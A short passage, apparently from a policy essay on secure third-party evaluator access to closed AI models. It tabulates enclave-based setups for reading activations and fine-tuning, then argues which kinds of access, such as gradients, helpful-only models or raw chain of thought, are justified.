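| Reading activations in an enclave | GLM-5.1 on eight chips | A model whose weights are secret |
| A standard interface for internals, with a controlled exit | Parts of Pour Demain's design; the ICML architecture is a proposal | The whole system with a developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other |
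| Fine-tuning a closed frontier model in an enclave | None found | Whether evaluators could keep both their training data and the developer's methods secret |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the same gap between the secure systems that are possible and those in use. This gap is a reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access to a closed model's gradients or letting them run custom training on it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a helpful-only model or the raw chain of thought, because METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with both and did not need a copy of the weights.
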